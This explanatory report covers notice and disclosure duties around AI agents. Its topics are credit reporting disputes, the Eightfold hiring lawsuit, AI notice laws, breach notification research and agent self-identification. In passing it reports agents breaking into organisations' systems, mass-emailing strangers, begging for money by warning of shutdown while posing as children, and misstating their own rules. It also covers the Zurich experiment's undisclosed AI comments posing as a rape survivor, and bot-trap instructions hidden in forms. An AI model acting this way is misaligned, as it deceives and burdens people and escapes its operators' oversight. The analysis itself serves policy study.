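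In a 2015 follow-up, the FTC contacted 121 participants whose disputes had not ended in their favour. Eighty-four still believed that at least one disputed item was wrong, and half of those planned to give up. Some were no doubt mistaken, but the agencies' investigations were also often shallow. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, found that agencies forwarded about 85% of disputes to the companies that had supplied the data, generally without the documents people had sent as evidence. A company that had made a mistake could then check the same wrong record and confirm it.

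Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose report showed a growing debt even after her card issuer had credited back the fees and interest. She alleges that three agencies did not investigate her disputes properly, and a judge in Illinois has let the case continue. Orrick (2025) reports that a court let the CFPB pursue a claim that an agency had wrongly put accounts back into people's reports. Both claims are unproven, but a person who has won a dispute may have to keep checking in case the error returns.

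#### Do they reduce fraud?

It is harder to tell whether alerts reduce fraud. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia used a large sample of credit files to follow people who had placed seven-year fraud alerts after identity theft. For many, the damage to their credit was small and temporary. For people who had low scores before the theft, scores often rose and stayed higher. The researchers thought this was because the theft had made them pay more attention to their files.

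This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the alerts stopped any fraud. People chose to place them, usually after most of the harm was done, and people who place alerts may be more careful with money in other ways.

Credit file alerts also miss much identity theft. Most cases involve an existing account, and spending with a stolen card number, for example, does not create an inquiry. In a 2014 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, 45% of victims had discovered the theft because a financial institution contacted them about suspicious activity. Banks were already watching the transactions, so they could warn their customers. Similarly, whoever can see what an AI agent is doing can warn people sooner than they would find out by checking a log themselves.

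### The lawsuit against Eightfold

Eightfold AI sells software that helps large employers sort job applications. On 20 January 2026, two applicants in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the company, alleging that it produced reports on applicants without the notices the Act requires.

Their complaint focuses on Eightfold's "Match Score", which rates how well a candidate fits a job from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold combines applications with outside data, including social media profiles, location data and internet activity, and adds its own inferences about people's personality and prospects. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) gives "team player" and "introvert" as examples of these inferences. The plaintiffs also allege that employers then typically look only at the highest-ranked candidates.

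Kistler has about 19 years of experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal through a web address that contained Eightfold's name. According to the complaint, she got no interview and received no separate disclosure, no copy of a report and no chance to correct one. It isn't clear whether a low score was the reason she got no interview, and without a notice she has no easy way to find out.

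Eightfold denies the allegations. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), it says its platform uses data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide. It also told the media that it does not scrape social media. In its motion to dismiss, it argued that the Act does not cover software that analyses information for employers' internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In its later reply brief, it added that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

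Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the motion on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by the end of that month. A ruling for the plaintiffs at this stage would only let the case continue.

#### A tool or a reporting agency?

Whether Eightfold should count as a reporting agency depends largely on where its data come from. If its software only compares a CV with a job description, it resembles a spreadsheet that the employer uses to sort applications, and it would be odd to call the spreadsheet's maker a reporting agency. If the software adds information from other websites or employers, it does much of what background-check companies do, and applicants face the same risk of errors they cannot see.

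In 2024 the CFPB published guidance along these lines, explaining that a company could count as a reporting agency if it scored workers using data from sources other than the employer that receives the score. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025. Epstein Becker Green points out that the withdrawal doesn't change the Act, so the court has to interpret the law without the guidance.

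TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* argues that the suit would stretch an old law too far and that legislators should deal with the matter. Congress did not have ranking software in mind in 1970, but it was already worried about computers, and the Act's definitions concern what a company does with information about people. A stronger argument for waiting for legislation is that the Act's notices would fit AI scoring awkwardly in practice.

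AI ranking could require many more notices than background checks do. Employers usually order background checks only for the one or two people they want to hire, while AI software ranks every applicant at the start. If 200 people apply for a job and the software's scores help eliminate 199, the employer might have to send each of the 199 a copy of the report and wait for replies before rejecting them. Showing applicants their profiles when they apply would be more practical, so that they can correct any errors before the software ranks them.

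Predictions are also harder to dispute than facts. Kistler could show that a profile lists the wrong degree, but she would have a much harder time showing that a score of 2.5 should have been 4 or that she is not an introvert. A right to correct a report is therefore most useful when the notice includes the underlying data, not just the score.

The prospect of damages gives companies a reason to settle these questions early. For wilful violations, the Act allows $100 to $1,000 per violation without proof of financial loss. Few applicants would sue individually over a missing notice, but lawyers may sue on behalf of all of them. A hypothetical class of one million applicants, with one violation each, could claim between $100 million and $1 billion.

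### New duties to tell people about automated decisions

Several newer laws require notice because a company uses AI, whether or not a reporting agency is involved.

| Law | Who must tell whom | When | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | Organisations that use certain high-risk AI to make or help make decisions must tell the people concerned | When they use it | 2 December 2027 |
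| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The same organisations must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, after a decision that seriously affects someone | See below |
| California privacy rules | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law must tell people about automated technology that replaces human decisions | Before using it, with more detail on request | 1 January 2027 |
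| Colorado SB 26-189 | Organisations that use automated technology in "consequential decisions" must notify the people affected | Partly depends on new rules | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers must tell applicants and employees about AI used in hiring, firing and similar decisions | When they use it | 1 January 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Employers must tell applicants and employees about automated technology used in employment decisions | When it interacts with them | 1 October 2027 |

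The EU's duties were to start in August 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 in areas such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2028 for other types of system. The right to an explanation in Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so people probably won't be able to use it until those rules apply. In the meantime, the GDPR entitles them to an explanation of certain fully automated decisions.

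*AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies agents that screen CVs or assess creditworthiness as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues note that many other agents are not high-risk. If a renter's personal agent looked up a landlord, Article 26(11) would not require that the landlord be notified, even if the renter then decided to look elsewhere.

California's rules cover decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education and healthcare, but only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They also let people opt out, with exceptions. If a recruiter properly reviews the software's ranking and has the authority to change it, the rules may not apply. The EU duty is broader because it also covers AI that only assists. This difference matters to someone the software ranked 180th out of 200, because a recruiter may be formally in charge but never reach their application.

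Colorado's original AI law never took effect. The state replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that drops duties such as annual impact assessments and focuses on notice and disclosure. Colorado published draft rules on 11 August and invited comments until 26 October. The AI company xAI had sued to block the original law, and it can renew its challenge once the rules are final.

Illinois already requires employers to give notice but has not settled what the notice must contain. Its human rights department proposed detailed rules in May 2026 and withdrew them less than three weeks later. Connecticut's law is more specific. According to Epstein Becker Green, employers should give the trade name of the technology, the kinds of personal data it analyses and how it assesses that data. The trade name, much like the agency's name in an adverse action notice, is useful because applicants cannot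 request anything from a company such as Eightfold if they have never heard of it.

A general notice that an employer uses AI can help people decide whether to apply, or warn them that a human may not read their CV. But it goes to everyone, including those who get the job, and most large employers will soon be using AI anyway. An adverse action notice goes to fewer people and shows them where to look for a mistake. If a person could get only one of the two, the adverse action notice would usually be more useful.

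### What AI agents lack

Notice works reasonably well for loans partly because three companies hold the files that most lenders use. A borrower who corrects an error at all three has solved most of the problem. Background checks for jobs and flats involve many more companies, so a correction at one may not reach the next. Errors on the open web are even harder to correct. If a renter's agent finds a false news story about a landlord and the agent's operator deletes the result, another renter's agent can find the same story the next day. The landlord needs to know which page the agent read so that they can ask its publisher to correct it.

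Credit agencies also hold dates of birth, addresses and usually Social Security numbers, which help them match the right person to the right file. Ramirez's case shows what can happen when software ignores such details. An AI agent may have only a name and a city to match. But when employers and lenders use agents, applicants have already supplied their details, so the employer or lender can check that the agent has found the right person and knows where to send a notice.

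The limit on permitted purposes protects people who never read a notice, because a company has to give an acceptable reason before it can see a credit report. Nobody has to give a reason for sending an AI agent to search the web, and most people would not want a law that required one. Without an agency that can refuse the request, people researched this way would depend more on notice for their protection than people whose credit is checked.

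Shi and DiFranzo's audit suggests that few agents come with anything like credit reporting's dispute procedure, which sets a deadline and requires an agency to delete what it cannot verify. An employer could supply much of this itself. It could have the agent save the pages it relied on, send them to the applicant before a refusal, and disregard any claim that the applicant disputes and the employer cannot confirm. None of this requires a central agency, though the employer would have to delay some decisions and disclose that it had looked into the applicant.

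## Do breach notifications protect the people who receive them?

Breach notifications probably prevent a little identity theft, although most people whose data a company loses either never hear about it or do little in response. Laws that also make companies tell a regulator seem to work better. But breach laws deal with personal data that someone has lost, exposed or tampered with, so an AI agent can enter a company's systems or deceive someone without anybody owing the victim a notice.

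### What breach laws require

If a hacker copies landlords' driving licences and bank details from a letting site, a breach notification law requires the site to tell the landlords. They can then warn their banks or freeze their credit before a thief borrows money in their names.

The second aim is to make the site take better care of the data. If it could keep a breach quiet, the landlords would suffer much of the harm from its poor security. Once it has to pay for letters and a helpline, and face bad press and perhaps lawsuits, it has a reason to spend more on preventing breaches. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, describes this as making companies deal with the true costs of a breach.

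California passed the first American breach notification law in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one. A company must follow the law of each state where the affected people live, so a shop in Oregon that loses Californians' data has to notify them under California's rules. In the EU, the GDPR covers notifying the regulator in Article 33 and the people affected in Article 34.

| | US state laws | GDPR |
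|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Usually a name combined with something like a licence or card number | Any personal data |
| What counts as a breach | In most states, someone acquiring the data without permission | A security failure that leads to loss, destruction, alteration, disclosure or unauthorised access |
| Telling the people affected | Often not required if harm is unlikely; deadlines vary | Without undue delay, if high risk is likely |
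| Telling an authority | Required in many states, usually the attorney general | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless risk is unlikely |

According to EU regulators' guidance, the GDPR's higher threshold for telling people is meant to spare them unnecessary notices. A company also doesn't have to write to people if it had encrypted the data so a thief can't read it, or if it has since removed the high risk. If individual letters would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

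American thresholds vary more. Thirty of the 51 laws in the 50 states and Washington, DC, had an exception for breaches that were unlikely to harm anyone (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*).

### Do the laws reduce identity theft?

The best-known estimate is that breach disclosure laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) reported it in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, using identity theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. States passed their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had just adopted one with changes in states that had not. An earlier version of their analysis, covering 2002 to 2007, put the fall at only 2%, according to Schneier.

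Even a perfect breach law would not prevent most identity theft. Romanosky and colleagues report that breaches at companies caused at most 35% of the identity thefts whose origin was known. Thieves also get personal information from stolen mail and wallets, and no breach law requires a notice about those thefts.

Later research is less encouraging about the basic duty to notify. Vaaler and Greenwood followed the states from 2005 to 2019 and found no lasting fall in identity theft or fraud, though they did find a fall between 2005 and 2010, which fits the earlier result. Perhaps the letters stopped alarming people, or criminals found other sources of data.

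Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, separated the laws into their parts. For each state that adopted a provision, he built a comparison from a weighted mix of other states whose earlier identity theft rates had followed a similar path. He then looked at how reports to the FTC changed:

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify people | Down 3–5% |
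| Right for people to sue | Down 3–5% |
| Duty to tell a state regulator | Down about 10% |
| Duty to notify even if the data were encrypted | Down about 10% |
| Duty to notify even if the company thinks harm is unlikely | Up about 5% |

The increase in the last row could be a sign of notification fatigue. If people get letters about harmless breaches, they may ignore the letter that matters. But these figures count reports of identity theft, not thefts. Someone who has just received a breach letter may check their bank statement, find an old fraud and report it, so a law could increase reports while helping people. These extra reports could also hide some of the benefit of the basic duty to notify.

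A small reduction seems more likely than none, but the basic letter is not a strong safeguard by itself. The larger estimate for telling regulators is particularly useful for designing notices about AI agents because it suggests that a notice can protect people who never see it.

### Where people drop out

Researchers have measured losses at each step of the rough model: reach, understanding and ability to act.

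#### Most people don't know about the breach

For *Now I'm a bit angry* (2021), Mayer, Zou and colleagues checked 413 participants' email addresses against Have I Been Pwned, a public database of breaches. It listed 73% of the participants in at least one breach. The researchers then showed each affected participant up to three of these breaches and asked whether they already knew about them.

In 74% of 792 answers, participants had not known that the breach affected them, and in another 8% they were unsure. They recalled learning of the breach from the company responsible in only 45 cases, or about 6%, and from independent notification services in the same number.

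Some participants had probably received a notice and forgotten it or thrown it away. Many of the breaches involved only email addresses and passwords, and the law may not have required a letter for every breach. People might be more likely to remember a letter about a stolen Social Security number. Even so, companies cannot assume that sending a notice makes people aware of a breach.

#### The letters are hard to read

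*You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) analysed 161 breach notices that companies sent to consumers in the first half of 2018. On a standard readability scale, 97% were difficult or fairly difficult to read. The median notice had 1,575 words, about six minutes' reading for an average reader, and recommended eight actions.

The notices were also vague about whether the reader had a problem. Seventy per cent used words such as "may" or "potentially" to describe the breach or the data involved, and 40% included a statement that the company had no evidence of misuse. That statement may have been true, but a company can rarely see what a thief does with stolen data. Only 64% gave the date or period of the breach, which readers need to know which bank statements to check.

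In 73% of the notices, credit freezes appeared only in an appendix. A landlord who read only the first page of a letting site's notice might see an assurance that the site took security seriously, but miss that a freeze can stop a thief from borrowing money in their name.

Companies tend to include what the law requires. Maryland, where Zou and colleagues obtained the letters, required companies to list the types of data involved, and 94% did. Of the 106 notices with section headings, 100 used the wording California prescribes, such as "What Happened" and "What You Can Do". A law requiring letters to put the most urgent action first would therefore probably change many of them, even outside the state that passed it.

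#### Few people do enough

People who know about a breach often act on it. In the survey by Mayer and colleagues, participants had already known about 143 of the 792 breaches and said they had changed a password in response to 87, which is 61% of the breaches they knew about but only 11% of the total. Most of the breaches with no reported password change were ones participants hadn't known about, whereas in the earlier hypothetical example, delivery had the least room for improvement.

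Measurements show that people do less after a breach than they report. *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2020) used data from 249 volunteers who had let researchers install software on their home computers. The software recorded passwords in a scrambled form that still let the researchers compare them. Sixty-three volunteers had accounts on one of nine sites that announced a breach, including Yahoo. Of these, 21 changed their password on the site afterwards, only eight of them within three months.

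Twelve of the 21 people chose a new password no stronger than the old one. The 21 had an average of 30 similar passwords each on other sites, which a thief could try next. Fourteen of the 21 changed some of these within a month, but only four each on average.

The researchers did not know whether the volunteers had received a notice, so the results don't separate people who ignored one from people who never got one. Some of the 21 may also have changed their passwords for other reasons, since the whole group made about 3,000 password changes in two years. The breach announcements may therefore have had even less effect than it appears.

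Mayer and colleagues contacted their participants again about six months later, and 108 replied. *Awareness, Intention, (In)Action* reports that they had changed the affected password in 42 of 122 cases. Four of 88 had frozen their credit, and only one response in nearly 200 mentioned a complaint to a consumer agency. Some people had forgotten, some thought the effort wasn't worth it, and some were resigned to breaches. Their resignation is understandable, since the email addresses participants gave had appeared in more than five breaches on average.

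Doing nothing can also be sensible, because most of these breaches did not expose financial data and a credit freeze is a lot of trouble for a leaked email address. The low figures are more worrying for serious breaches. Ten days after Equifax announced in 2017 that it had lost records on almost half the US population, fewer than 1% of people had frozen their credit, according to research that Zou and colleagues cite.

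Knowing about a breach may change how people feel more than what they do. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* (2026) surveyed 380 Facebook users before and after the company told people whether they were affected by the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained users' data. The news had a small to medium effect on victims' attitudes compared with those of other users, but a change of attitude does not protect an account.

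#### Protection that doesn't depend on the reader

A company can take some of the protective steps itself. Bhagavatula and colleagues recommend that regulators require companies to reset passwords after a breach. A forced reset protects everyone with an account on the site, including people who never open the email, but it doesn't change similar passwords they use on other sites. Kesari suggests enrolling people automatically in identity theft protection, so that they don't have to find the deadline in a letter and sign up before it passes.

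The same approach would work for many mistakes by AI agents. If a faulty agent has moved 10,000 bookings, its operator could ask the calendar's owner to restore them and then tell people what happened. A landlord whose booking was moved could still reply that the new time now suits everyone better, but the repair would not depend on the landlord reading the notice. Operators cannot reverse the disclosure of a secret in this way, or a payment that someone has already sent to a fraudster.

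### Do companies invest more in security?

*The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) concludes that notification duties encourage better security, but notes that researchers can hardly separate the effect of these duties from the effect of the rest of the GDPR, including its large fines. American states provide a better test because they adopted their notification laws at different times.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) uses records of the web server software that 213,810 companies ran. Old server software often has known security holes, so its age gives some idea of how careful a company is. After California passed its breach disclosure law, companies based there ran software that was 1.8–2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been, or about ten days newer by one estimate. Murciano-Goroff calls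 the effect modest, although it was larger at bigger companies.

Updating a server is only one part of security, and other researchers have found more substantial changes. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (2024) reports that companies had significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect. They were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* finds that companies became more likely to increase their investment in cybersecurity.

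Vaaler and Greenwood, by contrast, found no fall in either the number of breaches or the number of records exposed. One difficulty is that a notification law brings breaches to light that companies would once have hidden. If real breaches fell by a fifth while the share that became public rose by a quarter, the public count would stay exactly the same:

0.8 × 1.25 = 1

For this reason, Romanosky and colleagues thought counting breaches was unlikely to be useful and studied identity theft instead. Vaaler and Greenwood's result is therefore weaker evidence against the laws than it first appears. The evidence that companies changed their own systems is more direct, and it suggests the laws improve security somewhat.

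#### Customers mostly come back

It is less clear that companies improve because they fear losing customers. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports that digital payments fell by about 9% relative to cash immediately after a breach at an Indian food delivery platform, but soon recovered. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) reports no fall in revenue across 302 stores after a retailer disclosed a breach. Romanosky and colleagues cite research in which companies' share prices fell by 0.6% on the day they disclosed a privacy breach, but the effect did not last.

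Bhagavatula and colleagues mention a study with a stronger result, in which another retailer's customers spent significantly less after a breach. But many people cannot easily switch to a competitor, because the organization that lost their data is their employer, a tax office or a credit agency.

Companies may therefore be influenced more by the cost of the letters, the risk of a lawsuit and questions from a regulator than by the loss of customers. This matters for AI agents because a landlord who gets an unwelcome email from a renter's agent is not a customer of the agent's developer, and so cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere. Astronger influence from regulators would also fit Kesari's larger estimate for laws that involve them.

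### The critique of mandated disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make a much broader case against such notices. They argue that the disclosures lawmakers require about mortgages, surgery, privacy and many other things usually fail. A disclosure can fail because lawmakers choose the wrong information, because companies present it badly, or because people don't read it, understand it or use it to make a better decision.

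Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe two problems with the amount of disclosure. Overload occurs when one disclosure, such as a breach letter with eight recommendations, contains more than a person can absorb. Accumulation occurs when each disclosure is manageable but people get too many of them. A shorter letter helps with overload but not with accumulation. They also think lawmakers choose disclosure because it looks cheap and few people object to it, and that it can take the place of rules that would protect people better.

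Romanosky and colleagues quote another law professor, Fred Cate, who objects to breach letters whether or not breaches cause harm. If breaches do cause harm, he argues, a letter does too little and shifts the burden to the victim, and if they don't, it is an unnecessary cost.

The evidence largely supports these critics on the first aim of breach laws, helping people protect themselves. But Cate's dilemma is too simple, because a breach may be harmless to most people and serious for a few, and the company often can't tell which people are which. A woman hiding from a violent former partner has much more to fear from a leaked address than most people, and she can act on a letter that others throw away. Breach letters also have an advantage over the forms people sign before a mortgage or an operation, because they arrive after a specific event and can recommend a specific action.

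The critique is weaker against the second aim. A company may fix its servers to avoid having to notify customers, whether or not those customers would read the letters. People other than the recipients also use the notices. Zou and colleagues could study the letters because Maryland's attorney general publishes them, and Vaaler and Greenwood relied on a nonprofit's public collection of breach records. Journalists can use the same material to find companies that repeatedly lose data, and lawyers can use it as evidence in court.

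If companies send notices only to individuals, an outsider may never see that 50 landlords in different towns got the same one. Sending copies to a regulator or a public database makes it possible to spot the pattern without sending anyone another letter. When Zou and colleagues did their research, only five states published breach notification letters.

The GDPR requires organizations to tell the regulator about most breaches but the public only about serious ones. This makes sense because regulators can sort through reports of minor breaches, while ordinary people generally won't sort through a pile of letters. Fewer letters would also make fraudulent ones slightly easier to notice. The Digital Omnibus would weaken this approach by giving regulators fewer reports.

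### When an agent takes no personal data

Breach laws cover only some of the harm that AI agents can do to non-users. The table assumes that the person or organisation affected has not given the agent permission.

| What the agent does | Would a US state breach law apply? | Would the GDPR's breach rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies landlords' names and licence numbers from a letting site | Usually | Yes |
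| Gets into the site and opens those records without copying them | Depends on the state | Yes |
| Breaks into a system and changes a tenant's payment history | Usually not, unless it also obtains covered data | Yes, but people hear of it only if high risk is likely |
| Enters a company's server that holds no personal data | No | No |
| Lies to someone about who it is | No | Not for the lie itself |

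As the second row shows, a single word can determine whether a law applies. In Vaaler and Greenwood's summary, 33 of the 51 American laws applied when someone *acquired* data, 14 when someone *accessed* it, and four when it was misused or at risk of misuse. Some states have since amended their laws. An agent that reads a record has arguably acquired the data, particularly if its logs keep a copy, but a company that wants to avoid sending letters could argue otherwise.

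The GDPR's definition of a breach suits agents much better because it includes altering or destroying personal data, but it still requires a security failure. If a renter's agent moves a viewing in a shared calendar that it has permission to edit, the landlord is unlikely to get a breach notice, even if the change was a mistake.

Harm can also occur without a breach. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cancer survivor who is legally allowed not to tell an insurer about the illness. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations about the cancer helps fill in the insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital visits and a career break for health reasons, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. No one has stolen or leaked a record, so there is nothing to report in a breach letter.

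#### The wrong organisation has the duty

Breach laws generally place the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data, because legislators had in mind a hacker who would never write to the victims. In the agent incidents of 2026, the intruder's operator was often a well-known company that could have written to them. When Anthropic's agent got into an organisation's database, any duty to send breach notices would ordinarily have fallen on that organisation, which had not noticed the intrusion. The GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline doesn't start until the organisation becomes aware of the breach.

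An operator may have duties of its own if its agents obtain or expose personal data. KC and colleagues therefore treat Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR as relevant to the intrusion at Hugging Face. But if the agents had taken only software or test answers, those articles would not have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face anything.

Other reporting laws cover some attacks that don't involve personal data, including attacks on critical infrastructure and on companies listed on American stock exchanges. Again, the organisation that suffered the attack must report it, to the government or to investors.

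#### AI incident laws tell the authorities

New laws on AI incidents require developers to report to officials rather than to the people affected. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so most of the 2026 intrusions would probably not qualify. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

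Neither law requires the developer to tell the victims. KC and colleagues also point out that the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion had not been released, so the Act might not have applied to it.

A notification duty designed for AI agents would fall on the operator and apply when an agent gets past an access control, changes or deletes something without permission, or deceives someone in a way that could cause real harm, whether or not personal data are involved. It should not apply every time an agent opens a public web page, since Kesari's results suggest that notices about trivial events may do more harm than good.

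The operator should first tell the organisation whose systems the agent entered, because that organisation knows what was on them and how to reach its customers. Once the organisation knew of the breach, the 72-hour reporting deadline would start to run, and existing laws could protect the people whose data it held. If an agent deceived someone directly, the operator would need to tell that person, because other organisations may not know that it happened.

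## Should an AI agent identify itself when it contacts someone?

An AI agent that contacts someone should normally disclose that it is AI, and EU law has required most agents to do so since August 2026. But that summer, many people who received emails from agents that identified themselves as AI still didn't know who was behind the emails or how to stop them. A recipient also needs to know whom the agent acts for, why it is writing, and how to stop the messages or reach a human.

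### Four disclosures

Suppose the landlord receives this email:

> Hello! I'm an AI assistant. Is the flat on Mill Road still available, and has anyone complained about damp there in the past two years? Please reply by 5 p.m. today.

The landlord now knows that software wrote the message, but not whether the software is acting for a renter, a newspaper, a rival landlord or the council. The email doesn't explain the question about damp or the deadline, and the landlord has nobody to ask about either. If the agent writes again tomorrow, the landlord has no obvious way to stop it.

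A better email would be hardly any longer:

> I'm an AI agent writing for Ana Kovač, who would like to rent your flat on Mill Road. Has it had any problems with damp? You can call Ana on the number below, or reply "stop" and I won't write again.

Ana's name would probably be more useful to the landlord than knowing that an AI sent the message, because a landlord deciding whether to offer a viewing mostly cares who wants the flat. Knowing that the sender is an AI matters more when the recipient is about to rely on the sender's judgement or sympathy, or spend an hour on a careful reply that no person may read.

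### What the agent emails of 2026 disclosed

In August and September 2026, AI agents began emailing researchers, journalists and software developers who had never asked to hear from them. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces two such emails in full. In one, an agent calling itself Tenner wrote that it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The other described traps for bots that some websites put in their signup forms.

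Many more came from iLands, a platform where people set up agents that try to earn money online, partly to pay for the computing they use. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* reproduces an email of 8 September from an iLands agent called Christopher. The agent criticised how Kgomo was positioning a publishing tool and offered to write a memo on the subject.

| Email | Is it AI? | For whom? | Why? | How to stop it or reach a human? |
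|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenner to Schneier | Disclosed in the first line | No operator named | To share its findings | No information |
| Second agent to Schneier | Disclosed in the last paragraph | No operator named | To suggest its research for a link | Replies go to the agent |
| Christopher to Kgomo | Disclosed in the third paragraph and the footer | Only the platform named | To sell a memo | Recipient can decline; no human named |

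All three agents disclosed that they were AI, but none named a person. Kgomo could not tell who would take responsibility for the exchange, or whether someone had used the software to make contact or the software had done so on its own. Another agent, which wrote to the philosopher Toby Ord, mentioned a human operator who reviewed its publication decisions. Kgomo points out that the operator may never have approved the email to Ord.

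Recipients also can't rely on an agent's account of its own instructions. Tenner listed three rules from its operator, one of which was never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. Later in the same email, it said one of the three rules was to declare itself an AI in the first line of every post, which is a much stronger requirement than the rule it had quoted.

#### Honest emails can still be spam

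Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, received more than a dozen emails from iLands agents in three days, many offering to do research for about $25. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes how angry they made him. The first agent had introduced itself as AI, but his main objection was still that a company had sent bots to compete for his work and fill his inbox.

Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness at New York University, received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that nearly all began by mentioning Sebo's research, and most asked for money in some way. The platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised and wrote that a review had found no platform directive or human orchestration behind the emails, but that this made the burden on recipients no less real.

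Even if every email discloses that an agent sent it, the recipient can't tell how many more are coming. If 200 agents each send a researcher one polite email a month, the researcher gets about seven a day, though no single agent has been a nuisance. Telling Christopher to stop would not affect the other 199. After the complaints, iLands added a link that lets people unsubscribe from all its agents at once, which is much more useful than asking each agent to stop. Tang also said the company was considering limiting how many emails agents could send and checking whether several agents were contacting the same person.

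An AI label does not make a message fair. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that agents asked for $20 and warned that they would be shut down without it, sometimes while pretending to be children. A recipient may know that software wrote such an appeal and still feel guilty about ignoring it.

The disclosures did help recipients. The emails came from an iLands address or named the platform, so recipients could connect them, complain publicly and get an answer from the platform's founder within days. The volunteers who found traces of agents on small wikis earlier that summer had no such identifying information. The platform's name seems to have helped more than the admission that the senders were AI, and an operator's name would have helped further.

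#### Do agents gain anything by being open?

Tenner complained that websites' automated defences block bots whether or not they declare themselves, so every incentive favours concealment. This is one agent's report of about 20 hours online, and websites may have good reasons to refuse all bots. But the incentive is real, and an operator whose labelled agent is blocked may remove the label.

Some websites no longer rely on voluntary disclosure. The second agent that wrote to Schneier had read the application forms of 257 communities on Lemmy, a network of discussion sites, and found that eight contained instructions meant to catch bots. One form instructs bots to ignore the rest of the form and add 24 and 24. Humans skip the question, so an answer of 48 exposes a careless agent.

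Such traps catch only naive agents. A better approach would be to give agents something in return for identifying themselves, as Wikipedia does when it lets approved, openly declared bots edit. A letting site could offer declared agents a separate enquiry form that answers routine questions immediately and spares landlords the emails.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

In an experiment between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview without disclosing that the comments were AI-generated. In this Reddit community, people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A person whose view changes awards the commenter a "delta", which gave the researchers a measure of persuasion.

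The experiment compared three kinds of AI comment. For the first, the model saw only the post it was answering. For the second, it also received another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts. For the third, the researchers trained a model on comments that had previously won deltas. In their draft results, the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The experiment had no group of readers who knew the comments were written by AI, so it cannot show whether a label would have made them less persuasive.

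Some accounts falsely claimed personal experience, including one that posed as a male rape survivor, one as a trauma counsellor, and one as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The community required people to disclose AI-written comments, and the researchers later acknowledged breaking this rule.

The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the comments had gone up. The moderators complained to the university and informed the community on 26 April. Their announcement listed the accounts so that members could check whether they had argued with one. People who had discussed painful experiences with an invented survivor had to find this out by checking the list themselves, and some may not have seen the announcement.

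The researchers replied that the experiment would not have worked if people had known about it. They said they had reviewed every comment before it was posted. They also argued that the public needed to know how persuasive these models could be, because malicious groups could already use them in the same way. The university's ethics commission initially thought the project had produced important insights at minimal risk, but it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment deeply wrong, both morally and legally. The researchers eventually decided not to publish the results.

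The researchers' first argument justifies only a delay in notifying people. Telling them in advance would have changed how they responded, and researchers have long used temporary deception when they can't study something otherwise. The argument doesn't explain why this team didn't arrange, before starting, to notify each person at the end, or why a comment had to include a fictional rape. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using posts from the same community without experimenting on its members.

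### What the law requires

#### The EU AI Act

If an AI system interacts directly with people, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires its provider to design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Providers are roughly the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own names. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026.

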